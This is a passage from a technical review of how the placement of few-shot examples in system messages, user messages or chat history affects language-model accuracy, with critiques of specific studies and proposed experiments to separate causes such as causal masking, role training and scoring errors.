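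Results on the other tasks make the collapse on MMLU harder to explain. With the examples last, Cohere 8B fell to 7% on SQuAD but still scored 73% on ARC, which is also multiple choice and used the same answer-extraction steps. So the model could produce readable answer letters with the examples last. Something about the MMLU prompts or the format of MMLU's answer key may have made the failure worse on that task.

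Even Cohere 8B's high scores look doubtful. With the examples at the start of the system message, both Cohere models scored at least 11 points above Llama 3 70B and Qwen 72B on MMLU, but at least 9 points below them on ARC. An 8-billion-parameter model is unlikely to be so much better than these larger models at MMLU's subjects, which range from mathematics to law, and so much worse at the school science in ARC. The Cohere models may have been trained on MMLU questions, or the scoring may have been too lenient.

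The paper's tables also disagree with each other. The table of pairwise tests gives mean differences on MMLU that don't match the model scores.

| Comparison on MMLU | Difference in the table of tests | Difference from the model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Start of system minus end of system | −2.3 points | −0.6 points |
| Start of system minus start of user | −2.6 points | +0.1 points |
| End of system minus start of user | −0.3 points | +0.7 points |
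| Start of system minus end of user | +18.2 points | +23.8 points |
| End of system minus end of user | +20.5 points | +24.4 points |
| Start of user minus end of user | +20.9 points | +23.7 points |

Rounding can't explain gaps this large. The differences in the table of tests are consistent with one another, so they may come from another version of the experiment. In the last comparison, the test statistic is zero, which would mean that no model did better with the examples at the end of the user message. But Qwen 72B scored 82% with them there and 81% with them at the start. The main conclusion still holds, since both sets of numbers show small differences when the examples come before the question and a large loss when they come after it, but the exact p-values are less trustworthy.

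The paper is even less clear about how much examples help compared with zero-shot prompting. It gives two conflicting MMLU baselines, described earlier, and the 18% gain it reports for examples at the start of the system message fits neither. The chart of accuracy changes has an axis labeled "Percent Improved". If that means the share that improved, the chart counts gains without subtracting losses.

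The prompts may also have been too long for the models. According to the appendix, the models ran with a window of 1,000 tokens, which is the most text they could process at once. Five news articles with their summaries would rarely fit, and the appendix lists a limit of 8,192 tokens elsewhere, so the 1,000 figure may be a mistake. If it is correct, the software may have cut text from one end of long prompts, and moving the examples would then change which text the model received.

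Cobbina and Zhou published the study again in November 2025 at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. The model scores and both tables of tests are unchanged, so the mismatches remain.

### Whether larger models are less sensitive

Cobbina and Zhou describe a weak trend towards smaller placement effects in larger models. On MMLU, the gap between a model's best and worst placement is 2 to 4 points for the two largest models and 17 to 36 points for the four smallest. On AG News, the gap is 20 points for Qwen 1.5B and 1 point for Qwen 72B.

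There are large exceptions in between. Llama 3 8B has a gap of only 2 points on MMLU, while the much larger Mistral 8×7B has a gap of 47. On AG News, the largest difference between two placements before the question came from one of the bigger models, Cohere 32B, which gained 12 points when the examples moved from the start of the system message to the end. Size is also hard to separate from other differences, because the ten models come from four companies that train them in different ways. That problem is smaller within the Qwen family, where the trend from 1.5B to 72B is clear on AG News. On MMLU, however, the gap grows from 18 points at 1.5B to 30 at 7B, then falls to 2 at 72B.

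Part of the trend is trivial, since high accuracy leaves little room for answers to change. Qwen 72B, for example, scores 94% or 95% on ARC wherever the examples are placed. But on AG News, most models score around 80%, and the largest are still among those whose answers change least.

On tasks with longer answers, some large models were very sensitive to where the examples were placed. Llama 3 70B scored about 6 on GSM8K with the examples in either part of the system message, 12 with them at the start of the user message and 42 with them at the end. The researchers read this as a sign that a model's capacity changes the effect of placement. But these are F1 scores, which measure word overlap, and the exact-match column for GSM8K is blank. A reply that contained only the correct number would share few words with a solution written out in steps. The model may therefore have done the arithmetic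 correctly in every placement, but written out the steps only when the examples came at the end of the user message.

Cobbina and Zhou also tested six models on Booksum, a task of summarizing book chapters, with prompts of about 23,000 tokens. Qwen 72B and Llama 3 70B both did best with the examples after the chapter. Their ROUGE-L scores were 0.169 and 0.134, compared with at most 0.120 and 0.091 in the other placements. Llama 3 8B did best with the examples at the start of the system message. Prompts this long would not fit in the stated token window, so these results need the same caution.

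### Evidence from newer models

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have moved few-shot examples between the system message and the user message in models released in 2026. Three studies from that year test related changes.

Wang and colleagues compared placing examples before, after and on both sides of the sentence to classify. Across ten models, the share of items with at least one changed answer ranged from 13.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 61.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 32.5%. Placing all the examples after the sentence lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy by 26 points, perhaps partly because the prompt didn't end with a request, a problem described in the previous section. Even so, newer and more capable models aren't always steadier. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smaller model in the same generation as Sonnet 4.5, changed its answer on only 22.5% of items.

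Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, controlled the end of the prompt better, but tested the placement of bad advice rather than examples. Ni gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it normally answered correctly, along with a note naming a wrong option. The note appeared at the end of the system message, at the start of the user message, or between the options and the request for an answer. The request always came last.

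A bare note such as "The answer is B" led to errors on 10.9% of questions when it was in the system message, about 14% when it was at the top of the user message, and 21.7% when it came after the options. When a false argument followed the note, the order reversed, with errors on 67.2% of questions when the text was at the top of the user message and 40.4% when it came after the options. Moving text from the system message to the user message therefore changed the error rate by only a few points, while moving it past the question changed the rate much more. The reversal also makes it risky to assume that the most influential position is the same for every kind of text, including worked examples, which contain an answer as the bare note does, but to a different question.

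*Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) tests the boundary more directly by placing the same block of up to 160 writing rules either in the system message or in the user message before an essay task. Moving the rules to the user message raised compliance by 6.6 points for Claude Haiku and 5.1 for Qwen 35B. It lowered compliance by 8.7 points for Gemini Flash and 1.8 for Qwen 27B, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5. The move also reduced the estimated number of rules at which Gemini Flash's compliance starts to drop sharply, from about 82 to about 46.

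The effect would average close to zero across those five models, even though four of them showed a measurable change. Developers would need to test their own model to find out which message works better. The same may be true of examples, because the better message for them differed between Llama 3 70B and Qwen 1.5B in 2025.

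## Examples as earlier turns of the conversation

Placing examples in the chat history has the least published evidence. Neither Cobbina and Zhou nor Halil and colleagues tested it. The most direct comparison with the system message comes from two LangChain experiments in July 2024. In one, Claude 3 models improved greatly with examples in the chat history, but hardly at all with the same examples in the system message. Those models are several generations old, and they had to call tools rather than choose labels, so the result may not hold for classification.

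### LangChain's two experiments

LangChain's *Few-shot prompting to improve tool-calling performance* (2024) tests several OpenAI and Anthropic models on two tasks. In one, Query Analysis, the model reads a technical question and decides which sources to search and what to search for. For a question about case studies, for example, it should search both the documentation and the blog. The score is the share of expected searches that the model makes correctly. A second language model judges whether free-text search terms are close enough to the reference, and everything else must match exactly.

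Multiverse Math tests whether a model relies on its tools rather than its own knowledge of arithmetic. The tools have familiar names but follow altered rules. For instance, "add" returns the sum of two numbers plus 1.2, so adding the numbers from 1 to 10 takes nine calls and gives 65.8 instead of 55. An answer counts as correct only if the final number is right and the model made all the expected calls.

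LangChain put the examples either in one long string at the end of the system message or in separate messages between the system message and the question. The number of examples varied.

| Form of the examples | Query Analysis | Multiverse Math |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Tested | Tested |
| String in the system message | 13 examples | 3 or 9 examples |
| Messages, same examples for every question | 3 or 13 examples | 3 or 9 examples |
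| Messages, examples similar to the question | 3 examples | Not tested |

Both forms keep the text in the same order, so only the turn boundaries and the apparent author of the answers change.

On Multiverse Math, Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude 3 model, got 11% right with no examples and 75% with three examples as messages. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored higher with no examples. The Claude 3 models improved little or not at all when the examples were in a string, so almost all of Haiku's 64-point gain depended on presenting them as messages. The text of the post doesn't include the number of questions, but a gap this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance even with only 20.

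OpenAI's models gained much less from examples, if they gained at all. GPT-4o had less room to improve because it already scored above 75% without examples. That can't explain the small gains of OpenAI's weaker models, which scored lower without examples.

The results on Query Analysis are less clear. Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 16% with no examples to 52% with three similar examples as messages, but LangChain didn't test three similar examples as a string, so we can't tell how much the form mattered. The only fair comparison of the two forms is between the prompts with all 13 examples, where LangChain reports that messages "usually" did better. Three similar examples usually did at least as well as all 13, so the choice of examples mattered too.

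### Other differences between the strings and the messages

LangChain points out a weakness in its comparison. The strings in Multiverse Math used ChatML, which OpenAI created to mark who is speaking in a conversation, while prompts for Claude more often use XML-style tags. *Large corpora and large language models* (2024), which describes how to annotate grammar with Claude, recommends wrapping each example in such tags. LangChain didn't test a string with tags, so the Claude 3 models may have done badly because of the syntax, the placement or both. The results for OpenAI's models don't settle which, because those models gained little from examples in any form, even though ChatML should have suited them.

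Tool calling creates another difference, which matters more for anyone applying the result to classification. Chat interfaces store a tool call as structured data, with separate fields for the tool's name and arguments, then convert it into the form the model learned in training. An example in the chat history can show a call in exactly that form. An example written as a string can only describe the call in ordinary text, so the model has to work out how to turn the description into a real call.

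This difference mostly disappears in news classification, because the word "Business" is the same text in a system message and an assistant message, apart from the markers around it. LangChain's result is more relevant to classifiers that report their label through a tool call, as some software requires.

The content of the Multiverse Math examples may also have favored placing them as messages. LangChain made nine examples by talking to an agent that ran on Claude Sonnet. In four of these conversations the agent was right immediately, and in the other five the user helped it correct a mistake. In one of those five, the agent had to negate −100 with a tool that returns its input unchanged. The tool returned −100, but the agent answered 100 and corrected itself only after the user told it to look at the tool's output.

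A correction in an example looks like something the user has just told the model if the example is in the chat history, but like part of someone else's conversation if it is in the system message. The model may therefore be less likely to apply the correction to the next question when it appears in the system message. Classification examples usually contain only an item and its label, with no correction.

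Claude models may also have had an advantage because a Claude model wrote the assistant's replies in these examples. But this can't fully explain their larger gains, because LangChain wrote the Query Analysis examples by hand and the Claude models gained more than OpenAI's on that task too.

Examples that contain a whole conversation don't always help. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of research on longer conversations, describes a coin-guessing game in which Llama 2 and DeepSeek-LLM became less accurate after a single example and recovered only with more. The survey suggests that the models may have copied the course of that one game too closely. However, GPT-3 showed the same pattern on LAMBADA with prompts that had no turns, so the drop may come from having only one example.

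### Classification studies from 2026

*Much Ado about Prompting* (Çelebi and Penczynski, 2026) includes a multi-turn format in a study of text classification. The study tests whether codebooks, the detailed instructions that researchers write for human annotators, also work as prompts. In one task, the model decides whether a player in an economic game has made a promise. In the other two, it judges how many steps of strategic reasoning a player's message shows. The codebooks supplied 21, 13 and 5 worked examples for the three tasks, respectively.

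Çelebi and Penczynski compared five formats for few-shot examples with GPT 5.4: markdown headings, XML tags, plain delimiters, arrow notation and a multi-turn conversation. Their companion website presents the same worked examples in all five formats.

The article doesn't make clear whether the multi-turn format used real chat messages. It calls all five formats "in-prompt", and its standard procedure puts the instructions and examples in one system message, with only the text to classify in the user message. The multi-turn version may therefore have been a transcript written inside the system message, much like LangChain's ChatML strings. If so, the comparison tests the format of the examples and not their placement.

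Researchers regard chat history as a normal place for classification examples. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) describes a prompt in which user messages contain sample texts and assistant messages contain their correct classes. According to the paper, the assistant messages can come from a real or hypothetical conversation.

The closest evidence on short answers comes from comparing examples in the system message with examples in the user message. Accuracy differed by about one point on average when the order of the text stayed the same. Putting the examples in the chat history changes more of the prompt, so the effect might be larger. But a gain like Haiku's 64 points seems unlikely when the model only has to write one word from a list.

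### The effect of real earlier turns

The turns of a real conversation can also act as examples. To control a model's replies more precisely, *Retcon* (2026) adds instructions to the earlier turns of the current conversation, so that each turn becomes an example for the next reply.

The paper measures control by mean squared error, so lower is better. Without any separate example conversations, the error was 0.821 with Retcon and 1.621 with an ordinary zero-shot prompt. Adding example conversations lowered the error for both methods, up to a point. Retcon's lowest error was 0.544, with four example conversations, and ordinary few-shot prompting's lowest was 0.659, with eight.

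Neither the number of examples nor the length of the prompt explains the difference. Ordinary few-shot prompting had an error of 0.70 with 100 annotated turns, while Retcon had an error of 0.56 with 80 to 100. Retcon's added instructions make its prompts much longer, but it also did better than few-shot prompts of similar length, apart from one outlier.

This isn't a clean test of placement, because Retcon also changes the instructions and takes its examples from the conversation itself, which probably makes them more relevant than examples from other conversations. But it does show that a model in a long conversation may already have many examples of how to reply, even if the developer has supplied none. If the developer adds invented turns at the start, the real examples may eventually outnumber the invented ones.

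Earlier turns can also make answers worse. Neergaard, Qiu and Chersoni (2026), in *Is Length Really A Liability?*, tested three models on BoolQ's yes/no questions while varying the length and structure of the conversation. They found weaknesses that differed between models and didn't appear when each question was asked on its own.

When a developer puts five examples in the chat history, the model gets five worked answers and a conversation that is ten messages longer. Either could change its accuracy. A comparison with a zero-shot prompt can't separate the two effects, because the zero-shot prompt has neither the examples nor the extra messages.

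*TurnWise* (2026) isolates the effect of a longer conversation by giving a model the same request alone and as part of a conversation with up to eight user turns. The model doesn't need the earlier turns to understand or answer the request. To keep the conversations identical across models, the earlier replies all come from one reference model. Most models therefore receive replies they didn't write, presented as their own, as also happens with invented examples.

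### What developers and vendors recommend

Developers had little guidance when GPT-4 was new. In *Few shot learning with gpt-4*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one developer asked whether to put examples in the system message or in invented turns, and could find nothing about it in the documentation. Another user recommended neither and described putting them in a marked section at the start of the user message. In a similar thread, *Best Approach for Providing Examples*, a user called invented turns a common approach but warned that they can "taint" the context.

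An older LangChain guide, *Few Shot Examples*, presents alternating human and AI messages as the first way to provide examples, but says there is no solid consensus on the best method. LangChain's *How to use few shot examples in chat models* repeats this caveat and adds that the best prompt will probably vary between models.

OpenAI's official pages give conflicting advice on placement, and Google's older Gemma models have no system message to put examples in. For Claude, the usual advice is more about the number and format of examples than their placement. Future AGI, which publishes a prompt guide covering GPT-6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, reports that Anthropic currently recommends three to five diverse examples. Future AGI also recommends separating the parts of a prompt with XML tags or markdown headings. Tags are most useful when several examples share one message, because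 separate messages already have boundaries. Developers who follow this advice will tend to put examples in the system or user message, even though the Claude models LangChain tested did better with examples as separate messages. LangChain didn't test examples in tags, so its results don't conflict with the advice.

Future AGI suggests trying a zero-shot prompt first with reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. This saves tokens if the model already understands the task, but reasoning can't always replace examples. Çelebi and Penczynski found that in one of the strategic-reasoning tasks, with only a one-line instruction, examples raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 37.4 points, while turning on reasoning without examples lowered it by 11.5. The model probably needed to learn what the researchers meant by each level, which it couldn't work out by thinking longer.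 These figures don't show how much examples help once reasoning is on, or where to place them for a reasoning model.

### Costs and side effects

Examples in the chat history use about as many tokens as examples in the system message. A typical chat template adds about five tokens of markers to each message, and each example needs two messages, so the markers for 21 examples take up roughly 210 tokens. But examples in a single message also need separators, such as tags or the words "Item:" and "Category:", so the difference is small.

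The examples cost more than the markers, adding about 30% to 40% to the cost of the prompt in the codebook study. Çelebi and Penczynski compare this to the cost of a low level of reasoning, and find that examples improved accuracy about ten times as much as that reasoning did on the strategic-reasoning tasks.

Caching doesn't clearly favor either placement if the examples stay the same. If the developer selects new examples for every question, as LangChain did in one version of Query Analysis, the cached part of the prompt ends where the examples begin. This becomes expensive in a long conversation, because the provider has to process all the turns after the examples again at full price. Choosing the examples once, at the start of the conversation, avoids this.

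Examples in the chat history can also disappear during a long conversation. Many applications delete the oldest messages when a conversation becomes too long for the model, but keep the system message. Unless the developer protects the examples, the application will delete them first, and the model's answers may change partway through the conversation.

The model may also treat invented turns as part of the real conversation. Suppose a news classifier has the phone maker and striker headlines in its chat history, and a user asks it to list all the headlines in the conversation. The model may include both, although the user never sent them. It may also defend the label "Sports" as its own earlier decision. This rarely matters when a program classifies separate items, because nobody asks the model about its earlier answers, but it matters more in a chat product, where users can refer back to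 earlier messages.

Examples with tool calls are the hardest to write as messages. Besides requiring a result after every call, some models need an assistant message between the result and the next user message, according to LangChain. Some also reject a history that contains tool calls unless the request defines those tools.

If an example shows only the correct tool call, the developer may therefore have to invent both a dummy result and a closing reply. The Query Analysis examples probably needed this for some models, because the expected answer was just the call. Generic filler becomes part of the example, so a model that repeatedly sees an empty result followed by "Done" may learn to finish without using what a tool returns. Putting the examples in the system message as a string avoids the need for filler, because the interface doesn't check plain text for missing tool results. LangChain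 therefore advises developers to test both forms when their examples would need dummy messages.

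## Why the same examples work differently in different places

Examples placed after the question probably lower accuracy because of how attention works, and scoring errors exaggerate the loss on some tasks. Some models do better with examples at the end of the system message, and others with them at the start of the user message. Attention can't explain this, because the order of the text is the same in both positions. Unless those differences are noise, they must come from what each model learned about system and user roles in training. Cobbina and Zhou suggest attention and training data as causes of placement effects, but they didn't test either explanation.

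### Causal masking

Nearly all chat models are transformers, which represent each token as a list of numbers and update that list in a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention adds information from other tokens. A causal mask limits this to earlier tokens, because the model learns by predicting the next token and must not have access to it in advance. Later text therefore never changes the representation of earlier text.

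If the two labeled headlines from the earlier example come before the chip maker headline, they can affect how the model represents every word of it. If they come after, the model represents the chip maker headline exactly as it would without any examples. The model can still use that headline when it processes the examples and the markers after them, but it has to make the comparison there, just before it starts its answer.

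Causal masking should therefore lower scores when the examples come after the question, and scores should differ less among the placements before it. Cobbina and Zhou's average MMLU scores fit this pattern.

The most direct test varied the position of a reading passage instead of examples. Ok and Lee (2026), in *Lost in the Prompt Order*, gave 21 open models with up to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions about a passage. Accuracy averaged 69.3% when the passage came first and 54.5% when it came after the question and options, which was hardly better than with no passage.

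Ok and Lee then changed what the options could draw on.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Passage first, with attention from the options to the passage blocked | Accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5% |
| Passage last, with the options' representations copied from the passage-first prompt | Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 60.5% |
| Passage last, with the options repeated after it | Accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.8% |
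| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | The gap between the two orders shrank from 14.7 to 7.5 points |

Blocking attention lowered accuracy 12 points more than moving the passage did, so it probably disrupted the models in other ways too. Copying the representations is better evidence because it left the text unchanged and recovered about 40% of the gap.

Ok and Lee also ruled out forgetting as the cause, since the models could repeat the options at least as accurately when the passage came last. Among models without a causal mask on the prompt, the gap was only 2.3 points for the Flan-T5 family and almost zero for BERT and its relatives. The BERT result may be weaker evidence than it seems, because these are small, old models, and a model that mostly guesses would have no gap either.

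Repeating the whole prompt gets around the mask, because every token in the second copy can draw on the complete first copy. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2025) tested this on seven commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 tests and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt to the same length with periods didn't help. *PARTREP* (2026) reports that repeating only the least predictable tokens keeps most of the benefit, in models including the newer Gemma 4.

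The benefit of repetition nearly disappeared when Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step: there were 5 improvements, 1 loss and 22 ties. They point out that reasoning often starts by restating the question, which has a similar effect to repeating it. Putting examples after the question should therefore do less harm to models that reason before answering.

These results don't fully apply to few-shot examples. A model needs the passage to answer a reading question, but it can usually classify a headline without examples. If masking only made the examples useless, accuracy would fall no lower than the zero-shot level, so losing the examples can't explain Cohere 8B's 5% on MMLU, which is far below guessing. Qwen 72B has the same kind of mask and lost no accuracy on MMLU. Large models may be better at making the comparison late, but Ok and Lee's main experiments only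 included models up to 9 billion parameters.

### Attention sinks and induction heads

Cobbina and Zhou also argue that early tokens have a disproportionate influence on everything after them. They cite research on attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the very start of the prompt, that receive a lot of attention whatever their content. Attention weights have to add up to one, so the model must assign weight to some token even when no earlier token is relevant.

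Attention sinks are a weak explanation for placement effects. The first token is often a fixed marker that the template adds regardless of where the examples are, and a token can receive a lot of attention without contributing much to the answer. In Ni's experiment, the bare notes naming a wrong option misled the model most often when they were near the end of the prompt, which is also evidence against a general advantage for early text.

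Induction heads are parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. In a plain-text prompt that ends with "Category:", they would make the labels that followed "Category:" in the examples more likely. Cobbina and Zhou cite induction heads as evidence that attention concentrates on early tokens, but an induction head can find its match anywhere earlier in the prompt. Its effect depends on how closely the end of the prompt resembles the examples, and the resemblance is closest when the examples are in the chat history.

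### Where training data puts examples

A model may also use examples best in the position where they appeared most often in its training data. Post-training uses many sample conversations, and if most of the few-shot examples in them are at the start of the user message, the model is trained more on that placement. The best placement would then vary between companies, and even between models from one company if the training data changed.

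Differences in training data may explain the mixed results of moving examples between the system and user messages. But companies rarely publish this data, and no published study appears to have compared a model's best placement with the most common placement in its training data. Without that comparison, one could attribute almost any result to training data after the fact.

Unfamiliarity with the order doesn't seem to explain why models do worse when information comes after the question. Ok and Lee compared nine models before and after chat training, and the accuracy gap between putting the passage before the question and putting it after was nearly the same. Showing the models up to five examples in the less familiar order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. Comparing models before and after chat training can't isolate the effect of the system and user roles, because models normally learn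 those roles during that training.

Cobbina and Zhou propose, as future work, training a model on conversations in which the examples appear in random places. If habit is the cause, this should make the model less sensitive to the boundary.

### The authority of the system message

Many models also learn to give system text priority over user text. According to *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026), Wallace and colleagues trained models in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) to follow lower-priority instructions that were compatible with higher-priority ones and to ignore those that conflicted. If this training gives system text more weight in general, models should follow examples in system text more closely, including examples with wrong labels.

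Early tests found that models gave system messages only weak priority over user messages. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Geng, Li and colleagues gave six models contradictory instructions, such as a system message asking for at least ten sentences and a user message asking for fewer than five. The models followed single instructions 75% to 91% of the time, but when two instructions conflicted, their average rates of following the system message ranged from 10% to 46%. *IHEval* (2025) found that stating the order of priority in the prompt made no noticeable difference.

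Priority has since become stronger in many models. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI trained GPT-5-Mini on such conflicts and raised its average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) tested 32 model configurations for the security company HiddenLayer. On average, the models followed the system message's rule 84.6% of the time when a user request challenged it. GPT 5.4 scored 98.3% and Qwen 3 235B scored 60.4%. The tests differ from those of Geng and colleagues, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

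A message's authority doesn't convincingly explain why the placement of ordinary examples matters, because they rarely conflict with anything else in the prompt. A model trained as Wallace and colleagues describe should use compatible examples from either the system or the user message. Authority would matter more for an example with a wrong label.

The results for individual models don't fit the explanation well either. In the tests by Geng and colleagues, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model obeyed the system message 16% of the time, compared with 10% for an 8-billion-parameter one. But in Cobbina and Zhou's study, Llama 3 70B did better with examples in the user message, while the smaller Llama 3 models mostly did better with them in the system message. The Llama versions may differ between the two studies, so this is only weak evidence against the explanation.

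Models may not rely mainly on role markers to determine which text has authority. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned small open models to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. When they swapped the contents of the two messages, the outputs stayed largely the same. The models had apparently learned to recognize certain types of task as instructions, whichever message they were in.

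More varied training data reduced that problem, but the models then relied on how close text was to the start of the prompt. They were less likely to follow the main instruction when other text came before it. The same happened when the researchers changed only the position numbers that mark where each token is. Wang, Jiang and colleagues suspect that attention sinks make the start of the prompt an easy cue to learn.

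Long examples at the start of the system message might weaken the instruction by pushing it away from the start of the prompt, but the evidence is mixed. XSum and CNN/DailyMail both use examples that contain whole articles. Of the three placements before the question, the start of the system message was the worst on XSum but very slightly the best on CNN/DailyMail.

### Imitation of the model's earlier answers

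LangChain found that Claude 3 models used examples in the chat history far better than the same examples in the system message. Authority doesn't explain this difference, because *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) ranks conversation history below both the system message and the current user message.

A model's tendency to imitate its own earlier replies could explain this. Replies within one conversation usually share a style and format, so a model can learn in training that its earlier replies are a good guide to the next one. When the examples are in the chat history, their labels appear as the model's earlier replies.

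Induction heads, which are attention heads that copy what followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, could contribute to this difference. The marker that opens the assistant's turn comes before both the examples' labels and the real reply only when the examples are in the chat history. The model can then copy from labels that followed the same marker earlier.

Ordinary training also rewards copying well before chat training begins, because repetition helps a model predict text. *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) describes an experiment that trained language models to continue text with some of its words hidden. Hiding words that appeared again later made the models' predictions worse than hiding the same number of random words.

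If imitation causes the difference, examples in chat history should most affect the form of an answer, such as its length or whether it uses a tool correctly. Models should also copy wrong labels from chat history more often than from the system message. The closest published test, in *IHEval*, varies whether the model's earlier reply follows or breaks the format that the main instruction requires. To test placement, it would also need to quote the same reply as plain text in the system message.

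It is hard to show that it matters whether the model appears to have written the examples. Putting examples in the chat history may help only because it gives them the same form as the real exchange, as GPT-3's plain-text prompts did without any assistant role.

### Scoring errors

Scoring errors, such as the parse failures described earlier, may cause part of the drop in accuracy when the examples move. If so, a more tolerant scorer should shrink the gaps between placements, especially where accuracy is below chance.

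In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) made this argument about the wording of prompts. They tested seven models, including LLaMA 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks. Each benchmark had 12 prompt templates with different wordings or answer formats.

Where possible, the models were scored in two ways. The first used rigid methods that depended on the task. Multiple-choice questions were scored by comparing the probabilities the model gave to the options, and other tasks by word overlap or by extracting a final answer. In the second, Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether the response matched the reference answer.

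On ARC-Challenge, the harder part of ARC, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. The standard deviation, which measures how far scores typically are from their average, was 28 points under rigid scoring and 0.5 points with the judge.

The scoring method also affected how the models ranked. Hua and colleagues measured how closely the models' rankings agreed between templates, where 1 means the order was always the same. The table shows the average agreement for the same four open models under each method.

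| Benchmark | Rigid scoring | Model as judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rankings still varied a lot when the judge scored the answers. The judge wasn't necessary on MATH, a set of competition problems, where the rigid scorer could recognize equivalent mathematical expressions and agreement for all seven models was 0.96 under both methods.

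Hua and colleagues had people check Gemma 2's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions were marked the same way under every template, but on GPQA Diamond only 52% were. The paper presents this as evidence that templates hardly affect correctness, but it also means that Gemma 2 got almost half of those GPQA questions right with some templates and wrong with others. Better scoring stabilized average accuracy much more than it stabilized individual answers.

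The two scoring methods in the multiple-choice comparison differ in more than strictness. The judge reads the model's written reply, while the other method only compares option probabilities. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the model write an answer. Using both methods to score the same written replies would separate this effect from the effect of strictness.

As of December 2026, *Flaw or Artifact?* appears to have no direct published reply, but a later study limits its conclusion. Çelebi and Penczynski read labels directly from structured output instead of searching for them in text, and still found that changes in presentation affected the Qwen models.

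Hua and colleagues didn't vary where few-shot examples were placed, so their results only suggest how tolerant scoring would change placement effects. It would probably raise Cohere 8B's 5% score on MMLU, but it would be less likely to raise the low summary scores in Cobbina and Zhou's study. With the examples after the article, Qwen 1.5B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 3B all scored 0.01 on CNN/DailyMail for two-word phrases shared with the reference summary, compared with 0.12 to 0.15 in the other placements.

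Even a badly formatted summary of the right article would normally share more phrases than that. These models may have summarized one of the example articles or continued the list of examples. Llama 3 8B and 70B kept their usual scores with the examples last, so if every model had the same prompt length limit, truncation probably wasn't the cause. The examples seem to have changed what at least the three smaller models wrote about, not just the format.

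### Prompts that leave the answer open

An underspecified prompt may make a model more sensitive to every change, including where the examples are placed. If the prompt doesn't name the task or the possible labels, the model may give all the labels similar, tiny probabilities. A small change to the prompt can then change which label is most probable.

*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compares ten minimal prompts with ten fuller ones for each task. The minimal prompts had no instruction, and in the classification tasks they didn't list the labels. The fuller prompts described the task and gave the possible answers. The paper tests five small open models, each before and after chat training.

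On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20% to 30% across the minimal prompts and by 2% to 3% across the fuller ones. With minimal prompts, the model gave the correct kinds of answer probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 down to almost zero. A scorer that picked the most probable label therefore compared words the model would almost never write.

Pecher and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the correct answer from the models' internal representations. On AG News, it worked nearly as well with minimal prompts as with fuller ones, so the models had mostly identified the topic even when their output didn't show it. On multiple-choice questions, it was about 10% less accurate with minimal prompts, so the missing instructions seem to have affected the models' processing there as well as their output.

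Few-shot examples themselves fill some of these gaps. Adding two examples per label improved accuracy and stability most consistently. Fuller instructions did not always help. The clearest exception was AG News, where they did worse than minimal prompts when the researchers scored by probability.

Cobbina and Zhou's prompts were not minimal, which weakens this explanation for their results. Their AG News instruction names all four categories and asks for only the category, but Qwen 1.5B's accuracy still depended heavily on placement.

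Their MMLU and ARC instructions ask for the best option without specifying whether to give its letter or its text, so the model has to learn the answer format from the examples. If it makes less use of examples placed after the question, it may answer in a different format. Causal masking, an incomplete instruction and a strict scorer could together cause a drop in accuracy that none of them would cause alone.

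### Experiments that could separate the explanations

No published study appears to have run any of the following tests in full on the placement of few-shot examples.

| Experiment | What the explanation predicts | Closest published test |
|---|---|---|
| Regrade the same outputs with a more tolerant scorer | Scoring errors: gaps between placements shrink | Hua and colleagues compared scoring methods for different wordings |
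| Repeat the question after the examples | Causal masking: accuracy recovers | Ok and Lee repeated answer options after a passage |
| Swap the role names in the markers but keep the text in order | Learned roles: answers change | Wang, Jiang and colleagues exchanged the contents of system and user messages |
| Put wrong labels in each placement | Authority: models copy most from the system message. Imitation: they copy most from chat history | None found |
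| Keep the turn boundaries but rename the assistant in the examples | Imitation of its own replies: chat history loses its advantage | None found |
| Test every placement with short and full instructions | Underspecification: placement matters less with full instructions | Pecher and colleagues varied the instructions but not the placement |

Regrading is the easiest of these because researchers can reuse the old answers if they saved them. Graders should not know which placement produced each answer. They should also record separately whether each answer is correct and whether it uses the required format.

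Repeating the question makes the prompt longer, so the experiment needs a control with padding of the same length, like the one Leviathan and colleagues used. It should also repeat the question in prompts that have the examples first. If accuracy rises equally in both kinds of prompt, repetition helps in general, and the result is weak evidence about placement.

Swapping role names requires an open model, because the experimenter has to write the final string directly. Halil and colleagues ran a similar experiment, but they moved the boundary, which changes both its position and the role attached to the examples. Swapping the names would leave the boundary in place. The unusual order of roles could itself make the model perform worse, so the experiment would also need a zero-shot prompt with the same swap.

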